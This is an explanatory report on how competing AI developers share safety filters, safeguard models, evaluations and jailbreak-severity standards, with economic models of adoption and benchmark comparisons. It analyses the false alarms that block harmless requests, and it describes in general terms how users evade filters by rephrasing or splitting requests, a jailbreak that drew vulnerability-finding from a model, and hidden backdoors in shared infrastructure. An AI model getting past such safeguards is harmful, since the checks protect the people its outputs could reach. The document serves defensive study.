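# Shared safety components and standards among competing AI developers

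## What competing AI developers can share

AI developers are companies that train the models behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. They compete for customers, staff and technical leadership but face many of the same dangers. People try to get every company's model to write malware or explain how to make a weapon, and every company has to find out what a new model can do before outsiders do. Much of the protective work is the same at each company, so competitors can share parts of it.

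Frontier developers are those whose models are among the most capable at the time. Deployers, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, use a model in a product or service, often without having trained it.

### One request through a deployed system

A chatbot's user always interacts with more than the model. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that scientists, officials and company researchers from 11 countries discussed at a conference, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find security holes in a program. The request passes through an input check before it reaches the model, the answer passes through an output check, and a log records the exchange.

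The input check screens requests before they reach the model. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, builds this check from a list of harmless request patterns, a set of rules for known harmful ones, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The check immediately admits any request that matches the harmless list. It rejects any other request that the rules or Meta's model flags, and admits the rest. A developer can therefore use another company's component in this check and still decide how much weight to give it. In this design, Meta's model cannot block a request that matches the harmless list.

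Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. Those refusals are encoded in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can extract them and install them in a competitor's model. But developers can share the training material. They harden a model by attacking it and then training it on the attacks that worked, so they need a steady supply of examples. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

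An output check tests the model's answer before the user sees it, and developers can borrow one about as easily as an input check. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, passes both requests and answers through a program that its developers built on an open-source framework from another firm, Guardrails AI, which offers hundreds of ready-made checks. If an answer fails a check, the program can have the model correct it and then test the new version. When the answer appears on the screen as the model writes it, the user has already read the beginning, so the program instead cuts the answer off and shows a refusal.

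Finally, competing developers could share logging software or agree on a common record format. Developers need logs because a single question about a security hole may look innocent, even when it is one of a hundred from the same account. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that users of Claude Fable 5, a model from the frontier developer Anthropic, must let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Rivals could hardly exchange the logs themselves, which contain customers' private text, but they could share what investigators learn from them.

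Some developers build nearly all of this themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs, alongside trained refusals and later analysis of misuse. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic uses several layers because each sometimes fails. For example, users can get past a filter by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless.

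### Components, evaluations, standards and threat information

A shared component is a piece of software, a model or a dataset that several developers build into their own systems. Safeguard models, which read a request or an answer and judge whether it breaks a written policy, are the obvious example. The adopter gets a working component right away and, if it runs the component on its own machines, need not reveal anything to the maker. But it also inherits the maker's mistakes, and some flaws could be deliberate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. For systems that verify compliance with agreements, they suggest developing the code in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The same precautions would be sensible for safeguard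 models.

Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint testing gives developers consistent results and exposes blind spots specific to one company. Joint testing also requires developers to disclose more than installing a filter does. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a serious outside assessment increasingly needs to disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results.

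Test owners also have information to protect. A test question loses its value once developers can train on it, and some evaluators withheld their private questions from Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention rule. Tests of whether a model gives help with weapons are even harder to share, because the questions themselves may contain sensitive information. One solution is to share only the software that runs the tests. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, probably reveal nothing that matters to national security.

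A standard is a written set of requirements that several organisations agree to meet. In AI safety, developers have mostly written their own, and the same word can mean different things at different companies, so a government official learns very little from a model's risk rating alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares versions in which a "High" risk rating means that Meta does not release the model, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards, and Microsoft requires further review and mitigation.

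An episode in June 2026 showed the problems that can arise without an agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. After learning of the report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

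Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer can adopt such a scale without revealing anything,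 but when it reports a score, it admits that someone got past its safeguards.

The last thing competitors can share is information about threats. The main channel in 2026 is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *FMF Information Sharing* and a later *Progress Update*, both from the Forum, describe three kinds of information that members exchange under a March 2025 agreement: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, meaning who is attacking models and how; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The recipient gets a warning, perhaps before it is attacked, but the sender shows competitors where its own product is weak. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, so they do share some sensitive material. How much is hard to judge from outside because, as Felstead notes,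 the companies have published very little about how the exchange works.

### Ways of sharing

The simplest way to share is free publication. A developer puts code, data or model weights on the internet, and anyone can use them without asking. The developer cannot take them back, and has no duty to update them unless it promises to.

A licence lets the maker keep ownership and set terms, such as a fee or a ban on certain uses. Many free downloads also come with a licence, so they can have conditions too.

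With a hosted service, the maker runs the component on its own machines. The adopter sends each request there and receives a verdict. The maker can correct a mistake for every adopter at once, but it also sees all their traffic. This may suit a small deployer, but a frontier developer seems much less likely to send its users' questions to another frontier developer.

Competitors who don't want to depend on each other can give a project to a foundation, a neutral non-profit that owns it and runs it under published rules. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began this way under the Linux Foundation, which manages much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools and data, and OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects of their own (Willison, *Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). A founding platinum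 membership cost $350,000. These projects are infrastructure rather than safety work, but a foundation can own safety work just as well. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to write common criteria for checking whether AI systems meet standards.

A joint body goes further than a foundation that maintains code, because its members are the companies themselves and it may ask things of them. The Frontier Model Forum is one example. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another, a standards body they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

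### The developers and their interests

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as does Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the others. Some of these companies supply each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services while building competing models, so a failure of Anthropic's safeguards would affect them too.

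Other developers publish open weights, model parameters that anyone may download and run. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France are among the best known. Anthropic's users reach Fable 5 through systems that Anthropic or its partners control, so every request can pass through a filter, but someone who downloads a model can run it without a filter and retrain it to drop its refusals. A shared safeguard model therefore protects an open-weight model only if the deployer chooses to keep the safeguard on. Shared methods for removing dangerous material from training data would probably help these developers more, because it is harder to teach a model what it never learned than to remove its filter or refusals. These developers could not meet a standard that required them to monitor all use of their models.

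Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the voluntary accord that six large companies signed at the White House in September 2026, points out that the signatories already have the safety teams and outside tests the accord describes. If its terms became law, mid-sized and open-weight developers would have to build them from nothing. Gomez has a commercial interest in making his argument, but smaller developers would still face these costs.

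### What a competitor can afford to give away

The best-known argument for sharing despite all this is a comparison with aircraft makers in the *Singapore Consensus*. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but work together on safety information and standards. Similarly, some advances in AI safety give their owner little competitive edge, and every developer suffers when an accident or a malicious user does serious harm. The *Singapore Consensus* calls these "areas of mutual interest" and includes certain methods of verifying claims about AI systems, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also cited the airline industry in September 2026 when he defended the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

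Bucknall and colleagues give a way to test the comparison. They write about rival states, but most of their questions also apply to rival companies: whether the work would make everyone's models more powerful, help one rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. Shared protocols raise few of these concerns, since they mostly record what all the parties already know. Evaluations raise more, partly because they draw on sensitive knowledge, so the *Singapore Consensus* is probably too quick to list them beside standards.

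Developers have the least incentive to share safety work that also improves their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model both less likely to cause harm and more useful, so a developer that shares its best version of the method gives competitors part of what makes its own product valuable.

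Filters fall in between, and the aircraft comparison fits them less well. After the June episode, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding work, which annoys paying customers. A company whose filter could block the same attacks with fewer false alarms would have a better product and a reason to keep the filter to itself. It might still publish an older or simpler version. The United States similarly shared basic designs for locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental war would have been a disaster for both sides, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

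Even when a developer loses nothing by sharing, three questions remain. Who adopts the shared work, and who chooses not to? Who controls it once many companies depend on it, including what it blocks and when it changes? Who pays for its upkeep and for the damage when it fails?

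## What a developer gains and loses by adopting

A developer that replaces its own output filter with one that several competitors use pays only a share of the upkeep. If the shared filter also catches more, the developer's model does less harm, and the company loses fewer customers and faces fewer angry officials. Some benefits grow with the number of companies using the filter, which economists call a network effect. More companies report the attacks that got through, and a customer that has approved the filter at one supplier has less to check at the next.

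Engineers have to fit a shared safety filter to the developer's systems and test everything again, which may delay a release. The developer also loses some control. If the filter blocks harmless requests, the developer may have to wait for competitors to agree on a fix, and asking for one may show them where its product is weak.

A developer on its own could decide whether to adopt the filter by comparing the cost with the expected loss. Let *L* be the loss from a serious failure, *p* the chance of that failure without the filter, and *c* the cost of adopting, minus any savings on upkeep and any network benefits. If the filter removes the risk completely, the developer gains by adopting whenever *c* is less than *pL*. With a loss of 1,000 and a 10% chance of failure, the developer gains if adopting costs less than 100.

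### Why nobody goes first

What a company gains from a safety measure changes when another company's failure can also harm it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that doesn't. This happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, after someone checked in the bomb at Malta and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow. The paper's version for computer networks suits AI better, because a virus can spread to every machine on the network, while a bomb destroys only one plane.

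Let *q* be the chance that any one unprotected firm passes its failure on to a given firm, and *k* the number of other firms without protection. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second disaster does no further damage, so the damage to the firm depends only on whether it suffers any disaster.

- Without the filter, you escape if you have no failure of your own and none reaches you from the others. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ᵏ.
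- With the filter, only the others can hurt you, so the chance is (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

The difference is *p*(1 − *q*)ᵏ, and multiplying it by the loss *L* gives the value of the filter. A firm should therefore adopt the filter if *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)ᵏ. The filter helps only when its adopter's own failure would have ruined the firm and no other firm's failure would have, which becomes less likely as the number of unprotected firms grows.

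Take five identical firms, with *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000 and a cost of 60.

| Other firms without the filter | Value of the filter to this firm | Adopts at a cost of 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | No |
| 3 | 51 | No |
| 2 | 64 | Yes |
| 1 | 80 | Yes |
| 0 | 100 | Yes |

No firm adopts first, because the filter costs 60 and would be worth only 41 to a firm that adopted it alone. But if two firms do adopt, each of the other three has only two unprotected rivals, so the filter is worth 64 to each of them and they adopt it too. This is an example of tipping, in which the remaining firms gain by adopting once enough others have.

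The firms can remain unprotected even when the stakes are very large. If none is protected, each has a 63% chance of the loss and an expected cost of 631, compared with a cost of 60 each if all are protected. A lone adopter would save each of the other four firms about 92, but it cannot collect any of that saving.

(Kunreuther and Heal assume that *q* is no larger than *p*, since a computer can only pass on a virus it has caught. The example breaks this rule to make the steps easier to see. With *q* at 0.1 and a cost of 75, the values run from 66 to 100, and two adopters again bring in the other three.)

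Here, a firm whose rivals have all adopted the filter wants to adopt it too, so it needs confidence that they will. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma often used to describe safety among competitors, in which each company does better by cheating whatever the others do. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the cheapest way to get everyone to adopt is through the smallest group whose adoption would lead the rest to adopt. In the example, that group is two firms, but they have to trust each other and expect the rest to follow, because the filter is worth just 51 to a firm if only one other ever adopts.

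### What spills over between AI developers

An AI developer's failure harms its rivals mainly through the reaction to it, since the failure itself mostly can't spread to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the danger to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. After a comparable AI disaster, the public might lose trust in every developer, and in the extreme case the whole industry could shrink or collapse. Governments might also restrict all frontier models, including those of companies that had been careful.

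This spillover may be much smaller than what a developer loses from its own failure. The export controls of June 2026 hit Anthropic, although a rival's weaker model could find the same vulnerabilities. If *q* in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the filter would be worth 92 to a firm whose four rivals all lacked it, and everyone would adopt without waiting. The coordination problem is therefore serious only if developers expect to be harmed by each other's mistakes.

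Other assumptions in the example are too generous. Real filters miss some attacks. If this one prevented only half of a firm's own failures, it would never be worth more than 50, and no firm would pay 60 for it. The example also treats all firms as identical, but a failure at the largest AI developer would presumably frighten the public more than one at a small company. A rival's failure can also benefit a firm, because the rival's customers may switch to it.

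Unlike viruses, attackers also choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal discuss burglar alarms as a separate case. A visible alarm sends the burglar to another house, so each new alarm gives the remaining owners more reason to buy one. Similarly, someone who wants help writing malware will try whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. The alarm model seems to fit deliberate misuse better than the virus model does, and it makes adoption easier, at least among companies that sell access to their models. But if attackers can download a model that is nearly as good and remove its safeguards, filters on other models may just move the harm to that one.

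### Free riding

In the five-firm example, companies hold back because the others are unprotected, but they may also hold back because the others are already doing enough. The economist Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that which reason applies depends on how individual efforts combine.

Sometimes protection depends on total effort, as it roughly does when developers build a common collection of jailbreaks. Each developer contributes until the next hour of work costs more than the developer itself would gain. The developer that gains the most per dollar keeps contributing longest, which leaves the others no reason to contribute. In Varian's model, one party therefore does all the work, but too little of it, because it ignores what the others gain. Adding identical parties leaves the total unchanged, even though the amount that would be best for the group rises.

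In the best-shot case, only the largest effort counts. An open-source filter is an example, since a slightly worse filter adds little once a good one exists. One party again does all the work, and a large developer with a lot to lose might publish such a filter even if nobody ever gave it anything in return.

If an attacker needs only one badly protected model, safety is a weakest-link problem, and the least careful developer sets the level for everyone. That developer is the one that gains least from safety relative to its costs. Nobody can free ride, because nobody can rely on anyone else's extra effort, but doing more than the least careful developer is also pointless. Where costs differ, more developers make everyone less safe, since any newcomer may be the least willing yet.

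The order of moves matters too. In the weakest-link case, a developer that publicly commits to a high standard gives the others a reason to match it, up to the level that the least willing developer will support. When safety depends on total effort, a developer that moves first can avoid the work by committing to do nothing, which leaves the job to somebody else.

There is evidence that people who pay for protection often get little of the benefit. LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars, also protects the neighbours' cars because thieves can't tell which cars have it. According to research that Kunreuther and Heal cite, owners who install it receive less than 10% of its total benefit to society.

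Fees can correct some underinvestment in safety, but probably not all of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier's safety training helps all the firms, while each firm's own training helps only itself. When the supplier does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. The supplier may still invest too little, because each firm negotiates its fee separately and doesn't pay for the benefit to the others. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more. The supplier invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the amount of text, which discourages use.

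The maker of a shared safeguard would be in much the same position as Tsoy's supplier. However, Tsoy covers only ordinary mistakes that more training data can reduce, such as bad legal advice, and not catastrophic risks. The results also depend on the model's assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and specialist firms, and finds that a weak legal minimum can lower safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

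### Staying with a worse standard

Developers already have their own filters, tests and risk levels, which a common standard would have to replace. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains why even a better standard can fail to do so. When a product is worth more the more people use compatible ones, those who switch early bear most of the burden of incompatibility. Users may then stay with the old product even though they would all be better off with the new one, a problem the paper calls excess inertia. For example, a developer that moves to a common test can no longer compare its new model with its old ones, or with its rivals' models until they move too.

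If the industry switches to a new standard, anyone still using the old system is stranded, and the new standard may spread too easily. A developer that expects a switch therefore has good reason to help write the standard, preferably so that it resembles what the developer already does.

Sharing the upkeep of a component creates a similar problem while few firms have adopted it. Suppose each of the five firms pays 40 to install the filter, and the adopters split a further 100 for upkeep. If all five adopt, each pays 60, as before. But a lone adopter would pay 140, and even the third would pay 73 for a filter worth 64 to it. Three firms now have to commit before the other two want to join. If a foundation or a government covered the upkeep, each firm would pay only 40. The filter is worth 41 even to a lone adopter, so all five would adopt without waiting for the others.

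### The cost of delay

For frontier developers, delay may well be the biggest drawback. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, so can teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close presumably feels more pressure to skip precautions. Joint testing that reveals how advanced everyone's models are could therefore do some harm.

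Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Hidden capabilities make waiting harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The two models probably disagree because teams in the older one choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to what they learn about a rival's later moves.

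None of these models includes a shared safeguard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer by modelling more productive safety research, which is roughly what sharing should achieve. Gan's three labs start with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from an illustrative scenario rather than an estimate. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace. But because speed is now less dangerous, the labs put more of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains, so this is hardly an argument against sharing. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours waiting over racing, but a firm that waits for safety still moves as fast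 as safety does, so in both models better safety work lets developers go faster.

Gan's numbers also give a rough estimate of what a lab loses by delay. If one of three evenly matched labs arrives a month late, its chance of winning the commercial lead falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If that lead is worth 5,000 on the scale of the five-firm example, the delay costs the lab 82, which is more than the filter costs. Facing both costs, the lab would refuse the filter even if all its rivals had it. If every lab accepts the same delay, the loss from delay disappears, since only differences in arrival dates affect who wins. A common adoption date may therefore matter as much as a cheap component. The estimate depends on Gan's assumptions, because Gan chose the speed of the race in advance and then set the importance of arriving early to match it.

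Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to slow anyone down. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that hurts all players equally does not affect any player's decision, however large it is. A company that lets a rival go first suffers the same catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is the same whoever goes first, but it is much less convincing for a safeguard that lowers the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk also stops the race.

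### When a large firm wants the standard

Some costs of meeting a standard, such as writing the documents, hiring an outside auditor and keeping records, are the same for a company of any size. If they came to $4 million a year, a developer with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on them, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.02%.

The large developer might make money from the standard. If the standard drove out small competitors with combined sales of $400 million, and the large developer took over a tenth of those sales at a 25% profit margin, it would earn an extra $10 million after spending $4 million on the standard. It would gain even if the standard prevented no harm, which is one reason competition regulators are suspicious of rules that an industry writes for itself.

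These numbers are invented. A company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public. Some costs also grow with use. A filter that reads every request needs more computing power as traffic rises, so a small company pays less for it.

Shared components can also remove much of the small developer's disadvantage. If free tests and ready-made documents cut the fixed cost to $500,000, the small developer would spend 2.5% of its revenue instead of 20%. A large developer that campaigns for a strict standard but keeps its tools for meeting the standard private therefore deserves more suspicion than one that publishes them.

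### What the evidence says about the cost

Safety filters can make a model less useful, as the false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier show. So even if Tsoy is right to assume that extra safety training never has this effect, the assumption doesn't hold for filters.

Small error rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests would stop about 10,000 of them, or ten for every attack. Anthropic has a second model to answer flagged requests. A developer without one would annoy its customers more, so *c* can differ a great deal between companies installing identical software.

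Anthropic accepted the extra false alarms after the June episode. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, since a company that has just had a failure has good reason to raise its estimates of *p* and *L*. The decision is weak evidence about spillovers because the failure was Anthropic's own.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are partners in the draft scale for rating jailbreaks, also sell Anthropic's models, so they have more to gain than most companies from acting together with Anthropic. They are a plausible first group to lead other developers to adopt the scale, but it is too early to know whether others will follow.

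The airlines' record is less encouraging. Kunreuther and Heal point out that the industry's association could have made the case for screening bags, and that airlines could have refused transfers from any carrier that didn't screen. In the end the government had to require screening.

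## Safeguard models that any developer can install

A safeguard model is probably the easiest safety component for competitors to share, because it can check text without information about which model wrote it. IBM designed its Granite Guardian models to work with any language model, open or proprietary, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral have also published safeguard models that anyone can download.

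### From a message to a decision

Shieldstral is a small safeguard model that Mistral released in August 2026. The adopter sends it an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the message to judge. Like other language models, Shieldstral gives every possible next word a probability. The adopter's software calculates a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 60% and "no" gets 20%, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

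The software then flags the message if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the examples in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. Shieldstral doesn't block messages itself, so the adopter decides whether to refuse a flagged message, send it to a human reviewer or only record it. An adopter with ten rules can ask ten questions about each message, or one broad question if it doesn't need to know which rule the message breaks.

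OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole written policy along with the message. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so a reviewer can see which part of the policy it misinterpreted and reword it. The added text makes it slower than Shieldstral, which produces one word.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Early filters looked for forbidden strings of letters. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026). Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was the first to turn a large language model into a filter for requests and answers, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). It began with six categories of harm. Llama Guard 3 had 14 and covered eight languages (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

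A classifier with fixed categories learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones by training on thousands of examples that people have labeled. It is not given the policy that the labelers followed, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so changing the policy requires retraining. The first Llama Guard could adapt to new policies to some extent, according to *Defensive M2S*, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of many safeguards, lists no version of Llama Guard as supporting user-defined categories.

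Fixed categories also pass on the maker's view of what matters. OVHcloud's guide *Safety first* lists "politically sensitive topics" among the categories of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which the French cloud company offers, and remarks that American models tend to be very sensitive to hate speech. A video game forum might care more about posts that discuss cheating, one of OpenAI's examples of a rule that adopters could write themselves.

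gpt-oss-safeguard grew out of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on pairs of similar policies. It had a language model rewrite safe text so that the new version broke one policy but not the other, which forced Shieldstral to pay attention to the exact wording, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

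Most open safeguard models that came out in 2026 let adopters supply their own policy, writes Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. The current releases from the larger companies differ on this and on the languages they cover:

- **Google:** ShieldGemma (2024) checks text for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. ShieldGemma 2, which Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025), in *Safer and Multimodal*, introduced, checks images.
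- **IBM:** Granite Guardian 4.1 has built-in criteria and also accepts criteria that users write, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*. IBM trained and tested version 3.3 only on English.
- **Nvidia:** Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can use standard categories or the adopter's policy, and supports 12 languages, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026).
- **Alibaba:** Qwen3Guard (2025) has fixed categories but covers 119 languages, as Mozilla's guide to *Qwen3Guard* notes. Besides "safe" and "unsafe" it has a "controversial" verdict, which each adopter can treat as it likes.

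OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the newer gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break its policy. Its safeguard catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. It therefore catches 950 violations and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

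A different threshold changes both kinds of error. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows also use invented error rates.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 800 | 999 | 44% |

A company worried that its model could help someone build biological weapons might choose the low threshold, because missing a single request could be disastrous. A coding assistant that refused 50,000 harmless requests a day would soon lose customers. If people review every flag and each reviewer handles 500 a day, the middle threshold requires 22 reviewers and the high one requires four.

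If a message's score *s* is the true probability of a violation, a developer can calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of error does. Let *M* be the harm of missing a violation and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Flagging the message is worthwhile when *sM* is greater than (1 − *s*)*F*, so the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *M*). If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is 0.01.

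A score that is accurate on the maker's test data may be badly wrong on the adopter's traffic. If half the test messages were harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a message is harmful. On a service where only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds for the same message are 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. Each adopter therefore needs to set its threshold using its own messages.

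The rate of false alarms also depends on the kind of content. Nvidia ran Nemotron 3.5 on three collections of images and questions that the company assumed were harmless. The model wrongly flagged 0.1% of the science diagram collection but 6% of the scanned document collection. An insurer processing scanned claims would get many more false alarms than a school textbook publisher.

Developers can reduce false alarms by using two models. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant messages, which Safety Reasoner then examines. Suppose the service in the example adds a slower model that catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages. It would read only the 10,940 messages already flagged, and would flag 855 violations and about 200 harmless messages, so 81% of the final flags would be right.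 This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is less likely if they have similar training.

Careful checking still takes a lot of computing power. In some launches before October 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. A smaller company may prefer a model like Shieldstral, which runs on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

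### How the models compare in tests

Most comparisons use the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flags that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of violations caught). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1. The score depends heavily on how common violations are. The safeguard in the base-rate example would score 0.97 on a test where half the messages were harmful, but it scores 0.16 on the service's real traffic. An adopter can therefore use F1 to rank safeguards on the same test, but not to predict what share of flags will be right on its own service.

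In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 existing safeguards in 13 language settings. They took safety rules from official documents in each language and generated requests that broke or followed those rules. Basic requests broke a rule openly, while refined ones expressed the same aim in professional or bureaucratic language. They also ran the safeguards on six older multilingual test sets.

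| Safeguard | Basic violations caught | Refined violations caught | False alarms on basic requests | Average F1 on older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0.71 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 8B | 59% | 14% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 0.55 |

OpenAI's model is far ahead on the new test, but only because it could read the rules. Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each request, while the models with fixed categories had to rely on their training, which may not have covered that rule. Two fixed-category models beat it on the older tests, which use more general categories. A developer with unusual rules should probably choose a model that can read them, while one with ordinary rules may do better with a fixed-category model.

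(The highest scores in *BabelSafe* belong to BabelGuard, which its authors trained on data from the same project. Language models also wrote and labelled the test, and human annotators agreed with the labels 82% of the time.)

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested how well models follow long policies. The researchers, mostly from the Chinese developer ByteDance, used 1,000 conversations and asked each model to list every rule that a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B got the list exactly right 39% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5. When the policies included exceptions and conditions, the safeguard's score fell to 2% and GPT-5.5's to 35%. When the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts, the scores were 0.2% and 13%.

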